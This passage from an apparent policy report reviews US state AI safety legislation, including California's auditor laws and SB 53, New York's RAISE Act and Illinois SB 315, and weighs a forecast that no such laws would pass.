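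California has started to build stronger oversight of AI. On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, the laws regulate who may audit AI systems but don't require developers to hire an auditor, though an audit can reduce a company's liability. Nine days later, Newsom ordered agencies to speed up the work. His order also raised the possibility of placing independent verifiers inside frontier companies and developing a "kill switch" that the government could verify.

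In November the state proposed going further, with safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026). These recommendations for legislation are not yet binding, but they suggest that officials did not think a year of mandatory disclosure was enough.

There is still little public evidence on compliance, because incident reports, whistleblower reports and the quarterly summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general must publish anonymized totals every year, starting January 1, 2027. Until then, people outside government won't know how many incidents companies reported or how many employees complained. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, predicts that California's choices in implementing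 the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, before California finished SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and developers had to start registering with the state in November 2026, according to WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026) and Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). SB 53 does not require developers to register.

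The version that New York's legislature passed was stricter than SB 53 in other ways. It gave developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident, and it protected contractors as well as employees. Fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation of its transparency rules and $30 million for later ones. Those terms predate last-minute negotiations over the final text. SB 53 went further on one point, by requiring a transparency report for each new model.

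Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws as legislation based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. According to The Next Web, the New York and Illinois laws have stronger requirements than California's, and OpenAI supported both. OpenAI uses the term "reverse federalism" for an approach in which states adopt compatible rules until these become a national standard, which Calvin thought sounded like "normal federalism".

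### What is left of the outcome claim

State lawmakers enacted 144 AI-related laws in 2025, according to *2025 State of State AI Policy*, a review by the legislative tracking firm MultiState. Only 28 placed specific duties on private developers or deployers, and the review names two as AI safety laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Safety laws were rare, but a single one would disprove the claim that legislators would pass none.

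At the end of 2025, the outcome claim still held for Congress but not for the country as a whole, because state legislators had passed two laws. A defender could point out that neither was in force yet, since SB 53's duties began on January 1, 2026, and New York's were a year away. But this report counts a law once legislators pass it, as it did with the EU's Act.

The forecast's failure has practical consequences outside California. SB 53's definition of a frontier developer doesn't depend on where the company is based, and anyone can read the safety frameworks that companies publish under the law. Marchant's more cautious forecast still holds, since a disclosure law for a handful of developers is far from comprehensive.
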